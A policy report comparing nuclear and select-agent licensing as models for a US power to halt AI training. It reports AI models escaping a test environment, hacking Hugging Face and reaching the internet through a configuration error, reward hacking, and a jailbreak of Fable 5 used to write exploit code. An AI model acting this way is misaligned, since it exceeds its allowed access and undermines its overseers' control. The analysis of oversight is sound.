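# Nuclear and select-agent licensing as models for a federal power to halt AI training

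## What a stop power is and why US law lacks one for AI training

A stop power is a government's legal authority to order a private party to cease an activity, including work that the party never sells or exports. The US government holds such powers over a few kinds of dangerous work. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut down a privately owned reactor. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, officials can halt a laboratory's work with certain pathogens and toxins. No federal statute expressly gives any agency a comparable power over the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models, though several bills of 2026, above all the FRONTIER Act, would create one. The nuclear and pathogen laws are natural precedents because Congress and the agencies have already had to decide what needs permission, what justifies a stop, who may lift it and how work restarts.

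Governments often get part of the same result by weaker means. An export or sales rule governs transactions, so it can stop a company from shipping a product but not from making it. A funding condition binds only those who take the money. For example, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed in June 2026, requires agencies to end contracts with AI vendors that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A vendor that refuses to comply loses the contract but can keep its computers running. A company may also voluntarily pause the same work a regulator would want halted, but it chooses the scope and length of the pause and can change its mind.

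### The two agencies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the independent federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors and many civilian uses of radioactive material. It is illegal to run a commercial reactor without a license, or to hold special nuclear material (plutonium, uranium-233, and uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235) without authorization. The NRC can suspend or revoke a license, order a reactor to shut down, and make such an order take effect immediately, before any hearing. A firm that held enriched uranium but never sold any would still need authorization and would still have to obey the NRC's orders.

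The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. They keep a list of pathogens and toxins, called select agents, that includes the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. A laboratory that wants to possess, use or transfer a select agent needs a certificate of registration, which is equivalent to a license in nuclear law. Officials can suspend or revoke the registration, and the laboratory must then stop its work with select agents. The rule applies to public and private laboratories, whether or not they receive federal grants.

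Nuclear and select-agent licensing laws each apply to something clearly identified, enriched uranium in the first case and a named microbe in the second. For AI, the most likely equivalent is the training run.

### What a halt in training would stop

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a design that specifies how to combine them. Training adjusts the weights. A single training run uses thousands of specialized chips in a data center, often for weeks or months. In the first stage, the model learns to predict text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a familiar problem with this method, "reward hacking", in which a model earns the reward in a way its trainers never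 intended, by cheating on an assessment or doing something harmful.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in a training run. It is a rough measure of the run's size, and the FRONTIER Act uses it to define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and 100,000 such chips running at full efficiency would take about twelve days.

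Running a trained model to get answers is called inference, and offering it to users is called deployment. Withdrawing a released model cuts off its users, but the developer keeps the weights and can use them internally, train them further, or restore access. Halting training stops the weights from changing and leaves users unaffected. The developer can save a copy partway through and resume from it later, so the main losses are time and the use of its chips. A withdrawal is easier for outsiders to check, because customers notice within minutes that a product is gone, while only the developer can readily see whether a training run has stopped. Withdrawal hardly works if the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

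The distinction between power over training and power over deployment matters mainly because some of the danger arises before release. During reinforcement learning and internal tests, a model may write and run code, use tools and reach networks. In July 2026, models at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). An agency with power only over deployment would have had no authority over that test.

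### Executive Order 14409

The federal government's main statement on frontier AI in 2026 is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2 and which leaves developers' participation voluntary. Under its text, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. They may also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft, due for signature on May 21, allowed up to 90 days, according to Mondaq (2026).

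Section 3(c) bars reading section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This covers the "development" of new models, which includes training, as well as their release. It does not remove any existing power, and section 5 preserves the authority each agency already had by law. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but it gives nobody the right to stop a training run that might lead to a break-in.

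The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes one weakness of such a scheme, which is that a major developer may decline to take part. A second weakness is that the 30-day window counts back from a release to partners, so a company could train a model for months, and use it internally for months more, without the window opening. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critical account, the administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check what participating companies are expected to do.

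### The export controls of June 2026

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department found a compulsory tool in export law. On June 9, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity could use it. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, a "jailbreak", and used it to have the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, according to Lau and colleagues.

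The letter came at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. On June 26 Commerce allowed roughly 100 vetted companies, agencies and laboratories to use Mythos 5 again. It rescinded the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, puts the outage at 18 days.

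The Commerce Department acted quickly and against an unwilling company. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the instrument as an "is informed" letter. In such a letter, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security confidentially tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The bureau can do this without first making a rule or inviting comment. Judged only on speed, the letter is comparable to an immediately effective order from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

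But the letter covered only sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreign nationals in the United States, which export law treats as a "deemed export" to the person's own country. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable 5 throughout. Training a successor in an American data center with American staff is neither an export nor a deemed export. The letter that ended the episode has the same limits. As quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), it lifted the license requirement for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer". An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a foreign country, not a transfer inside the United States.

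Export law can affect training indirectly, by restricting who can work on it, but it is a poor way to target a dangerous run. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) identifies model weights as the cleanest target for an export control, which would shut out employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein notes that these may include the researchers needed to fix the fault. The control might badly disrupt training at a company with many foreign engineers but would not affect a rival doing identical work with an all-American staff.

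Lawyers also disagree about whether the letter was valid even for access. Rozenshtein describes it as the first enforcement of export controls on access to an AI model, and thinks the legal framework is at least plausible on its face. A model's answers might count as controlled "technology" if they supply information necessary for, say, cyberattack software. The Harvard Law Review essay is more skeptical, because a user sends a prompt and receives a reply without ever seeing the weights or the source code. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and has said that merely potential access to technology does not amount to releasing it. The skeptics seem to have the stronger argument on access. Even Rozenshtein notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export jurisdiction to foreign remote use, which would have been odd if the jurisdiction already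 existed. The dispute hardly matters for training, since the government needs a foreign recipient on either reading. The sanctions power that the essay considers as an alternative has a similar limit, because it covers things like foreign exchange and property in which a foreign national has an interest.

The government also improvised the terms for lifting the order. Officials first told WIRED that Anthropic would have to guarantee that nobody could circumvent the guardrails on any of its frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. They settled for a new filter that, by Anthropic's account, blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The Commerce Secretary reserved the right to "reevaluate" if the company failed to keep its commitments. No statute or published rule specified in advance what would be enough. In late June the White House asked OpenAI,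 without a legal order, to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. OpenAI had planned an open launch but agreed.

### The companies' own pauses

Developers voluntarily stopped at least some AI training in 2026. On August 7, OpenAI said it would slow work on its next model, Astra, because of its possible cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official told the press the company had "voluntarily informed the administration". The government had no other role in the decision.

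OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives a fuller account of the pause. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller-scale training continued. The pause was therefore several measures that differed in scope, and a government order to stop training would have to define its scope in advance. OpenAI also adopted a standing rule that if its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and otherwise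 are expected to pause the activity.

About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorized actions. Most of that training had resumed by the time the pause became public, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training restarted on October 1, and OpenAI gave its account of the restart on October 23.

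These episodes are decent evidence that a developer can halt frontier training for two weeks and then resume it, which weakens any claim that a legal halt must ruin the project. They are weak evidence of outside control. The public knows the scope and length of each pause mainly from the company that made it, and outside evaluators came in at the companies' invitation. The nonprofit METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI safety, found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). No official had to approve OpenAI's restart.

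Promises to pause have proved just as easy to revise. Anthropic had committed to halting the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026, Axios notes. Commercial pressure also discourages pausing, since both companies were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar stock offerings and each could lose customers to a rival that kept going. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

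### The position in December 2026

By the start of December 2026, Congress had not created a power to halt AI training. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and that Representative Lori Trahan, who wrote it with a Republican partner, is reworking it and may go ahead alone. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, so the prospects for legislation may change. The Commerce Department issued a rule on November 16 that relates to training compute, but it concerns Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through overseas data centers.

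Many proposals for new authority also cover only the release of models. In a roadmap, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asks for government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Anthropic, while objecting to the June directive, said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. A law based on either proposal would have given officials a proper procedure for Fable 5 but no power over the training runs that OpenAI and Anthropic paused themselves.

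## Forbidden unless licensed: how nuclear and pathogen work comes under federal control

An American company may generally do whatever the law does not forbid. To stop it, an official has to find a statute the company has broken or persuade a court that the company is causing harm. AI training is in this position today. Nuclear and pathogen law reverse the default, making the work illegal until the government permits it. An official who doubts that a project is safe can withhold permission without first proving harm, and a prosecutor has to show little more than that the work went ahead without permission. This advantage is greatest before the work begins, because an agency needs grounds and a procedure to revoke a license.

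### From monopoly to license

Nuclear licensing began as a relaxation of stricter federal control. The first Atomic Energy Act, of 1946, kept nuclear material and the plants that made it largely in government hands. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies build and own reactors under license. The Atomic Energy Commission issued the licenses until the 1970s, when Congress abolished it and gave that work to the NRC.

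The act still contains traces of the monopoly. Section 41 makes the government the exclusive owner of plants that produce special nuclear material, except for plants the Commission has licensed and research facilities too small to make enough for a weapon within a reasonable time. The government also owned the material itself until 1964, when Congress repealed section 52. Power companies could still lease their fuel from the Commission after that, but the act ended those leases by mid-1973.

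This history limits how well the nuclear precedent fits AI. The companies that took out the first reactor licenses were gaining a new right. AI developers already train models freely, so a licensing law would take away a freedom they have now, and they would probably fight it harder. Pathogen law is closer on this point, because many laboratories already held the microbes when Congress began requiring permission.

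### Nuclear materials

The act divides radioactive material into three classes and regulates special nuclear material most strictly. Section 57 bars anyone from acquiring, owning, possessing, transferring, importing or exporting it without a license from the Commission under section 53. A specific license names its holder, while a general license covers anyone who meets its terms. The Commission must refuse a license if it finds that issuing one would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or an unreasonable risk to public health and safety. A licensee has only the rights to the material that the license defines, and the terms must ensure that no user can build an atomic weapon. The Commission may exempt classes or quantities of material that it finds harmless to both security and public health and safety.

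The U.S. Congress also provided for materials nobody had thought of in 1954. Under section 51, the Commission can add a material to the class if it finds that the material can release substantial quantities of atomic energy and that adding it serves the common defense and security. The President must agree in writing, and the change then goes to the energy committees of Congress for thirty days before it can take effect. An AI law would also need a way to update its regulatory hook (the thing or act to which the law applies), probably far more often, and requiring the President to sign every revision would be burdensome.

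Source material is raw nuclear material, chiefly uranium and thorium. Section 62 requires a license to receive, transfer, import or export it once it has been removed from the ground, except in quantities the Commission considers unimportant. Section 63 lets the Commission license and distribute source material for research, medicine and industry.

Byproduct material is mostly material that reactors and particle accelerators have made radioactive, and hospitals, factories and farms all use it. Section 81 forbids anyone to make, own, possess or transfer it without authorization. The section also has its own stop power, under which the Commission must recall material it has distributed if the licensee fails to observe the safety standards, or uses the material differently from the way the application described, even if nobody shows that use to be dangerous.

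States do much of the everyday licensing. Under section 274, a state can become an Agreement State by signing an agreement with the NRC to take over the licensing of source and byproduct material and small quantities of special nuclear material. The NRC still licenses reactors. An Agreement State's standards cannot diverge freely from the NRC's. For example, a state license to dispose of certain radioactive wastes is accepted under section 81 only if the state's requirements are compatible with the NRC's.

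### Reactors and other plants

Section 101 separately makes it unlawful to manufacture, possess, use or transfer a "utilization or production facility" without a license, except for military work that the act authorizes elsewhere. Roughly, a utilization facility is a reactor, and a production facility is a plant that makes or separates special nuclear material. A company would break the law by possessing an unlicensed reactor, even if it never switched the reactor on.

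Section 103 covers commercial licenses. An applicant's work must serve a useful purpose in proportion to the material it will use, and the applicant must be equipped to meet the safety standards and agree to give the Commission technical information. Licenses last up to 40 years and are renewable. The Commission "shall issue" licenses to applicants who meet these tests, so it cannot refuse them arbitrarily. But it must refuse anyone if, in its opinion, the license would endanger public safety or the common defense, which leaves it considerable discretion.

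Research reactors also need a license, but section 104 treats them more lightly. In it, the U.S. Congress told the Commission to impose only the minimum regulation that safety and security allow. The same section keeps commercial plants from passing as research by limiting how much of the annual cost of owning and running the facility may go to sales. No more than 75 percent may go to selling energy or other services, and no more than 50 percent to selling energy. An AI law would also have to decide early how to treat research. Most developers could plausibly describe a training run as research, so an outright exemption might leave very little to regulate.

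### Permission to build is not permission to operate

A reactor takes years to build, and in 1954 Congress required two separate approvals. Under section 185, the applicant gets a construction permit, builds the plant, and then asks for a license to operate it. The danger is that the second decision becomes a formality once the money has been spent. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961) arose from a dispute over this danger.

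The company applied in January 1956 to build a fast breeder reactor, a relatively new type that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. The Commission's own safety advisers were noncommittal at best, but the Commission issued a provisional construction permit that August without a public hearing, which the law then allowed. Three labor unions intervened to oppose the permit. After long hearings, the Commission kept it in force because it found "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of this general type could run at that site without undue risk. It put off the definitive finding about the actual design until the operating license stage. A federal appeals court held that the Commission had to make the definitive finding before construction began.

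The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, with two justices dissenting. The majority pointed out that even after the building is finished, section 185 requires the applicant to update its information and the Commission to find that the plant will comply with the law, and it allows the Commission to refuse the license for good cause. Utility and industry witnesses had complained to Congress in 1954 that a company might spend heavily and then be denied a license, but Congress did not change the wording. The majority also thought it sensible to wait, because reactor designs were changing quickly and a problem that looked insoluble at the start might be solved during construction. The company and the government both conceded that the Commission had no authority to consider the company's investment when it ruled on the operating license. The majority said the company was building "at its own risk" and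 might lose its money.

Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, thought this was naive. He read the act as requiring the Commission to make the safety finding when it granted the construction permit, not later. Once the applicant had spent millions, he argued, momentum would favor the applicant over the public, and "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry when the bill was before the Senate. The majority replied mainly by listing the remaining safeguards and declining to assume that the Commission would exceed its powers. That presumption is reasonable for a court, but it doesn't answer Douglas's point about how officials behave under pressure.

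The legal rule would be valuable in an AI statute because a developer that had spent billions of dollars on chips and data centers could not claim that the expense gave it a right to train, or to keep training. Douglas's worry would also apply, which is a reason to do as much of the review as possible before the spending starts.

The comparison is weak, though, because a half-built reactor without fuel is inert, while a half-trained model may already be able to run code and reach networks. A closer parallel is the final stage of the scheme that the U.S. Supreme Court described. Even a licensed reactor had to reach its full power of 100,000 kilowatts in steps, with a public hearing at each step and no further increase until the Commission was satisfied. A training run could in principle proceed the same way, with tests at set points and permission required to continue.

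### How pathogen law came to cover possession

Congress reached the same default for pathogens much later and in stages. A federal rule that took effect on April 15, 1997 covered only laboratories that sent or received select agents. A laboratory that already held anthrax and never shipped any had nothing to comply with, which is roughly the gap that export law has for AI. In 2001 Congress added a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 175b, that bars certain people, such as convicted felons and fugitives, from possessing select agents, but it still did not require laboratories to ask for permission.

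After the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001, Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, whose central provision on human pathogens is 42 U.S.C. 262a. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the CDC's parent department, put that provision into effect with *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002). The new rule covered possession and use as well as transfer, and allowed work with select agents only for a lawful purpose and in accordance with the regulations. It left exports to the Commerce Department. The government therefore has separate laws for exporting pathogens and for working with them inside the country, but of these two kinds of law, it has only an export law for AI.

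Laboratories were already doing this work, and enforcing the new default immediately would have shut them down. HHS instead phased in the requirements between February and November 2003 and issued provisional certificates so that laboratories could keep working while the government finished vetting their staff, as HHS's final rule of the same title (2005) recounts. The stated aim was to protect the public while minimizing the disruption or termination of research. A law that required licenses for AI training would need a similar transition, or it would halt training at every frontier developer when it took effect.

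### Deciding what goes on the list

The select-agent system regulates only the agents on a list. The HHS Secretary draws up the list and must consider how each agent affects human health, how contagious it is and by what routes, and whether vaccines or treatments work against it. The Secretary may add other criteria. The Department of Agriculture keeps a parallel list for threats to animals and plants, and the two departments jointly regulate agents that appear on both.

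In 2002, HHS explained how it had applied the criteria. It listed monkeypox because the virus resembles smallpox and is highly infectious as an aerosol. It left out yellow fever because there is an effective vaccine, and camelpox because nobody had associated it with human disease. Some toxins are covered only above a set quantity.

HHS first proposed to cover the "full-length" genetic material of listed viruses, but commenters pointed out that someone could delete a single unit and have equally dangerous material that the rule didn't cover. HHS instead chose to regulate material that can produce an infectious or replicating virus. It also dropped a proposal to regulate any smallpox sequence of 100 units or more, because related viruses, including the one used in smallpox vaccine, share many of the same sequences. An AI law that relied on a single number, such as a compute threshold, could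 similarly miss dangerous systems just below the threshold and cover harmless ones above it.

HHS must review the list at least every two years, but the latest review took nearly five. The CDC asked for comments in March 2020, and its advisory committee finished its meetings that December. The proposed rule appeared in January 2024, and the final rule, HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), took effect in January 2025. The main change was the removal of species of *Brucella*, a bacterium that mainly infects livestock. Of 335 comments, 325 favored removing one or more of the species and two favored keeping them. In all, five agents came off the human and agricultural lists, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. The pandemic may explain part of the delay. The delay mostly meant unnecessary paperwork for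 *Brucella* researchers, but the same delay in adding a new danger would be more serious, and AI capabilities change a great deal in five years.

### Permission for the laboratory, the person and the experiment

To register, a laboratory must name a responsible official with the authority to ensure compliance. It must also have plans for safety, security and emergencies, train its staff, keep records and accept inspections.

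Individuals need approval as well. The Justice Department, in practice the FBI, carries out a security risk assessment of each person who will have access. In 2005, HHS defined access to include the ability to gain possession of an agent as well as actual possession. Someone who never touches the samples but can open the freezer would seem to need approval. Applied to AI, the same definition would cover every employee able to copy a model's weights, whether or not they worked on training.

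The exemptions are narrow and come with deadlines. A hospital laboratory that identifies a select agent in a patient's sample does not have to register, but under the 2002 rule it had seven days to destroy the sample or send it to an eligible laboratory, and had to report the most dangerous agents immediately. Federally approved products, such as licensed vaccines, are exempt when used for their approved purposes. Agents in their natural environment are also exempt. In 2005, when herpes B was still on the list, a macaque that had caught the virus naturally was not regulated, but virus deliberately extracted from it was.

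Under 42 CFR 73.13, even a registered laboratory needs separate approval in advance for what the regulations call restricted experiments. One kind would give a select agent resistance to a drug, where the agent is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control. Another would construct genetic material containing the genes for certain extremely lethal toxins. Since 2021 the rule has also covered experiments that create hybrids of the SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19. These experiments require separate approval because of what they could create, even in a laboratory that the government already trusts with the starting material.

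This seems to be the most useful part of pathogen law for AI. A frontier developer may be competent to hold and run its current models and still propose a training run that would create something much more dangerous. If the agency approved only the company, it would miss that danger, but it would be overwhelmed if it had to approve every run. Under a rule like section 73.13, it would review only runs with a specified kind of risk. Such a rule would be harder to apply to AI, because a biologist who sets out to make a microbe drug-resistant knows what the result is supposed to be, while an AI developer often learns what a model can do only after training it.

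### The laboratory in Reedley

The system can miss a laboratory that never registers. In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, a town of about 25,000, noticed a foul smell and a garden hose coming out of a supposedly vacant warehouse. The building housed an unlicensed laboratory with vials labeled as pathogens. Its operator, Jia Bei Zhu, had moved there from Fresno after a customer's lawsuit led to a court-ordered inspection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted* (2026).

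Local officials had trouble getting federal help. According to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the FBI declined to investigate, and CDC staff hung up on city officials more than once. The CDC came only after the city's congressman, Jim Costa, intervened. It identified at least 20 potentially infectious agents from their labels, but refused to test the samples or examine the unlabeled vials, even when the city offered to pay.

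The CDC saw "no evidence" of select agents, according to a passage from the committee's report reproduced in *FBI and CDC Slammed for “Dropping the Ball” on Illegal California Biolab* on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection. The committee objected that nobody could know this from reading labels, and concluded that it could not fully assess the risk. Han reported in the South China Morning Post that the CDC cited protocol for not testing. Newsweek (2023) carried the agency's response disputing the criticism. The committee seems right that labels are weak evidence. It was less convincing when it argued that samples marked COVID needed testing because SARS-CoV is a select agent. The listed virus caused the 2003 SARS outbreak, and a different virus causes COVID-19.

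The Reedley case showed two gaps. The first is that many microbes that can make people seriously ill are not select agents, and a private laboratory that holds them and takes no federal money has no equivalent duty to register. Costa and the committee called for Congress to look at such gaps. The second would remain even if the list were perfect, because inspectors visit laboratories that have registered, and nobody had told them about this one. It was found through a lawsuit and a garden hose. KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty* reports that in early 2026 investigators found another suspected laboratory linked to Zhu, in a Las Vegas house, after a tip from someone who had worked there.

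In May 2026 a federal jury convicted Zhu of wire fraud and conspiracy over faulty COVID tests, of distributing adulterated and misbranded medical devices, and of lying to the Food and Drug Administration about his identity. The criminal case did not rest on the pathogens either. His sentencing was postponed in August, to allow a motion for a new trial, and again in October, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

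### Who and what each law covers

| Subject | What needs permission | Who needs it | Who grants it | Main exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Special nuclear material (sections 53 and 57) | Owning, possessing, acquiring, transferring, importing or exporting it | Any person or company | NRC; Agreement States for small quantities | Classes, quantities or uses that the NRC exempts |
| Source material (sections 62 and 63) | Receiving, transferring, importing or exporting it after removal from the ground | Any person or company | NRC or an Agreement State | Quantities the NRC considers unimportant |
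| Byproduct material (section 81) | Making, owning, possessing, transferring, importing or exporting it | Any person or company | NRC or an Agreement State | Classes, quantities or uses that the NRC exempts |
| Reactors and production plants (sections 101, 103 and 104) | Making, possessing, using, transferring, importing or exporting them | Any person or company in the United States | NRC | Authorized military work |
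| Select agents (42 U.S.C. 262a and the parallel agricultural law) | Possession, use or transfer | Public and private laboratories | CDC or Department of Agriculture | Diagnostic samples within deadlines, approved products, agents in nature |
| Access to select agents | Possession, or the ability to gain it | Each individual | CDC or Department of Agriculture, after an FBI assessment | Work covered by an exemption from registration |
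| Restricted experiments (42 CFR 73.13) | The specific experiment | Laboratories already registered | CDC or Department of Agriculture | Experiments outside the specified kinds |

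## How the NRC stops licensed work

Most shutdowns that NRC rules require happen without an NRC order. The license specifies when the reactor must shut down, and the operators do it themselves. If that isn't enough, the agency can demand information, get the licensee to agree to a pause, issue a formal order or go to court. In extreme cases, it can seize the nuclear material or run the plant.

### Limits written into the license

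Under 10 CFR 50.36, a license to operate a reactor must include technical specifications, which are limits and conditions that the applicant proposes and the NRC approves. The applicant derives them from an analysis of how the plant would behave in various accidents. In an example from an explanatory NRC text, if the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the specifications impose the same limit.

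The strictest specifications are the safety limits, which apply to variables, such as pressure, that operators must control to protect the barriers holding in the radioactivity. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the licensee must shut it down, even if no one has shown that exceeding the limit hurt anyone or was likely to. The licensee must also notify the NRC, investigate the cause and record how it will prevent a repeat. The reactor may not run again until the Commission authorizes it.

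Automatic devices should normally keep the reactor from breaching a safety limit. The specifications include the settings that trigger these devices, which must leave enough margin for a device to act before the reactor reaches the limit. Licensees must also test and inspect their equipment, since a plant could otherwise run for months with a broken backup system.

Limiting conditions for operation set the minimum performance that safe operation requires from equipment such as an emergency pump. When a plant fails to meet one, the licensee must shut down the reactor or follow a remedy that the plant's technical specifications allow, such as repairing the part within a set time. After such a shutdown, Section 50.36 doesn't require the NRC's permission to restart once the plant meets the condition again.

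Requiring federal approval to restart after every equipment fault would keep many safe reactors idle. Congress could likewise require approval to restart AI training only after more serious failures. A developer might have to stop a training run until it fixed a broken monitoring tool, but it would need an official's approval to restart if the model had escaped its test environment.

Rigid limits can be dangerous in an emergency. Until the early 1980s, NRC rules did not let a licensee depart from its specifications under any conditions. In 1982 the NRC proposed letting licensees take reasonable action outside them when public safety immediately required it, provided they reported it promptly. Section 50.54(x) of the rules now allows this. Section 50.36 also lets plants that reprocess used fuel keep running if shutting down would further reduce the margin of safety. AI training probably needs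 less of this flexibility because a paused run has no heat to remove, although the developer would have to keep its security systems working.

### Why a limit set in advance works faster

Before issuing a stop order, an official has to learn what happened, decide whether it is dangerous enough, and write down reasons that will survive a challenge. With a technical specification, the NRC and the licensee do most of this work before the reactor starts. During operation, the operators only have to compare a reading with a preset limit. Because they see the reading before the NRC does, the reactor should already be shutting down by the time the agency hears about a breach.

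The licensee also has fewer grounds to contest a shutdown. It accepted the limit as a condition of its license, so running the reactor past the limit is a violation even if the NRC could not have persuaded a judge that a shutdown was necessary. Delay works against the licensee after a breach of a safety limit, because the reactor must stay shut until the NRC allows it to restart. When the NRC relies on a discretionary order instead, the reactor keeps running until the agency issues one.

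A safety limit covers only dangers that somebody foresaw and could measure, and it is only as reliable as the analysis behind it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Race to Resolve the Boiling Water Reactor Safety Limit Problem* describes a limit that requires a boiling water reactor's power to be below 25 percent whenever its pressure is below 785 pounds per square inch. Computer analyses by GE showed that in one kind of malfunction, the pressure could fall below 785 before the power fell below 25 percent. Earlier analyses had missed the problem because they assumed that high water in the reactor would trigger a shutdown in time.

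The NRC can also relax a limit when complying with it becomes expensive. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plants Get Minor Paperwork Tweaks* (2026), a summary of an NRC notice from that June, explains that the agency can amend a license before the usual comment period ends if delay could force a plant to shut down or cut its output, provided the agency finds that the change involves no significant hazards consideration. This is sensible when a limit is needlessly strict, but the agency may be deciding whether to relax a limit just when the licensee most wants it relaxed.

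For AI, the main difficulty is choosing the limits. Engineers can calculate fairly well how much pressure a pipe will withstand, but nobody has a comparable theory of when a model becomes dangerous, so limits based on events seem more practical than limits based on a capability score. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious security alarms looks a little like a limiting condition for operation. OpenAI wrote that rule and can change it, but if it were a license condition, the company would need the government's consent to weaken it.

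### Questions and agreements

A demand for information requires a licensee to answer the NRC's questions in writing and under oath, so that the agency can decide whether to change or withdraw the license. The demand does not stop any work, but it makes the licensee commit to answers that the NRC can act on.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC ordered every operating power reactor to take extra protective measures. It issued that order in February 2002. On December 2, 2005, it demanded that the operators say whether they accepted that the order required certain strategies for coping with large fires or explosions. All of them replied that it did not. The NRC settled the dispute in June 2006 with a new order that made key strategies mandatory but did not accuse anyone of a violation. The new order took effect immediately and gave the plants 120 days to finish the work.

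A confirmatory action letter records steps that a licensee has agreed to take, which may include keeping a plant shut until the NRC is satisfied. The letter does not bind the licensee as an order would, but the NRC can issue an order if the licensee breaks its promise, and both sides know this when they negotiate. The letter lets the NRC stop work quickly without having to prove its case, and the licensee avoids a formal order.

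An owner who chooses to shut down a nuclear plant may still need the NRC's approval to restart it. In 1997, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined three troubled plants: Millstone, Salem and Cooper. According to its report, *NRC's Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*, the owners had shut the plants down themselves but could not restart them until the NRC agreed. OpenAI did not need such approval for its restart in October 2026.

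The NRC can make an agreement binding by putting it into an order. A licensee that consents in writing gives up its right to a hearing and to judicial review on the points it has agreed to. The order then has the same force as one issued after a hearing. For an AI agency, such orders would be a useful option between relying on a company's public promise and imposing a halt that the company contests.

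### Orders to modify, suspend or revoke

The NRC's main tool against an unwilling licensee is an order under 10 CFR 2.202. The regulation (eCFR, *§ 2.202 Orders*) lets the agency modify, suspend, or revoke a license, or take other appropriate action. Suspension stops the licensed work temporarily, and revocation ends the permission to do it. A modification can also stop work by adding a condition that prohibits it.

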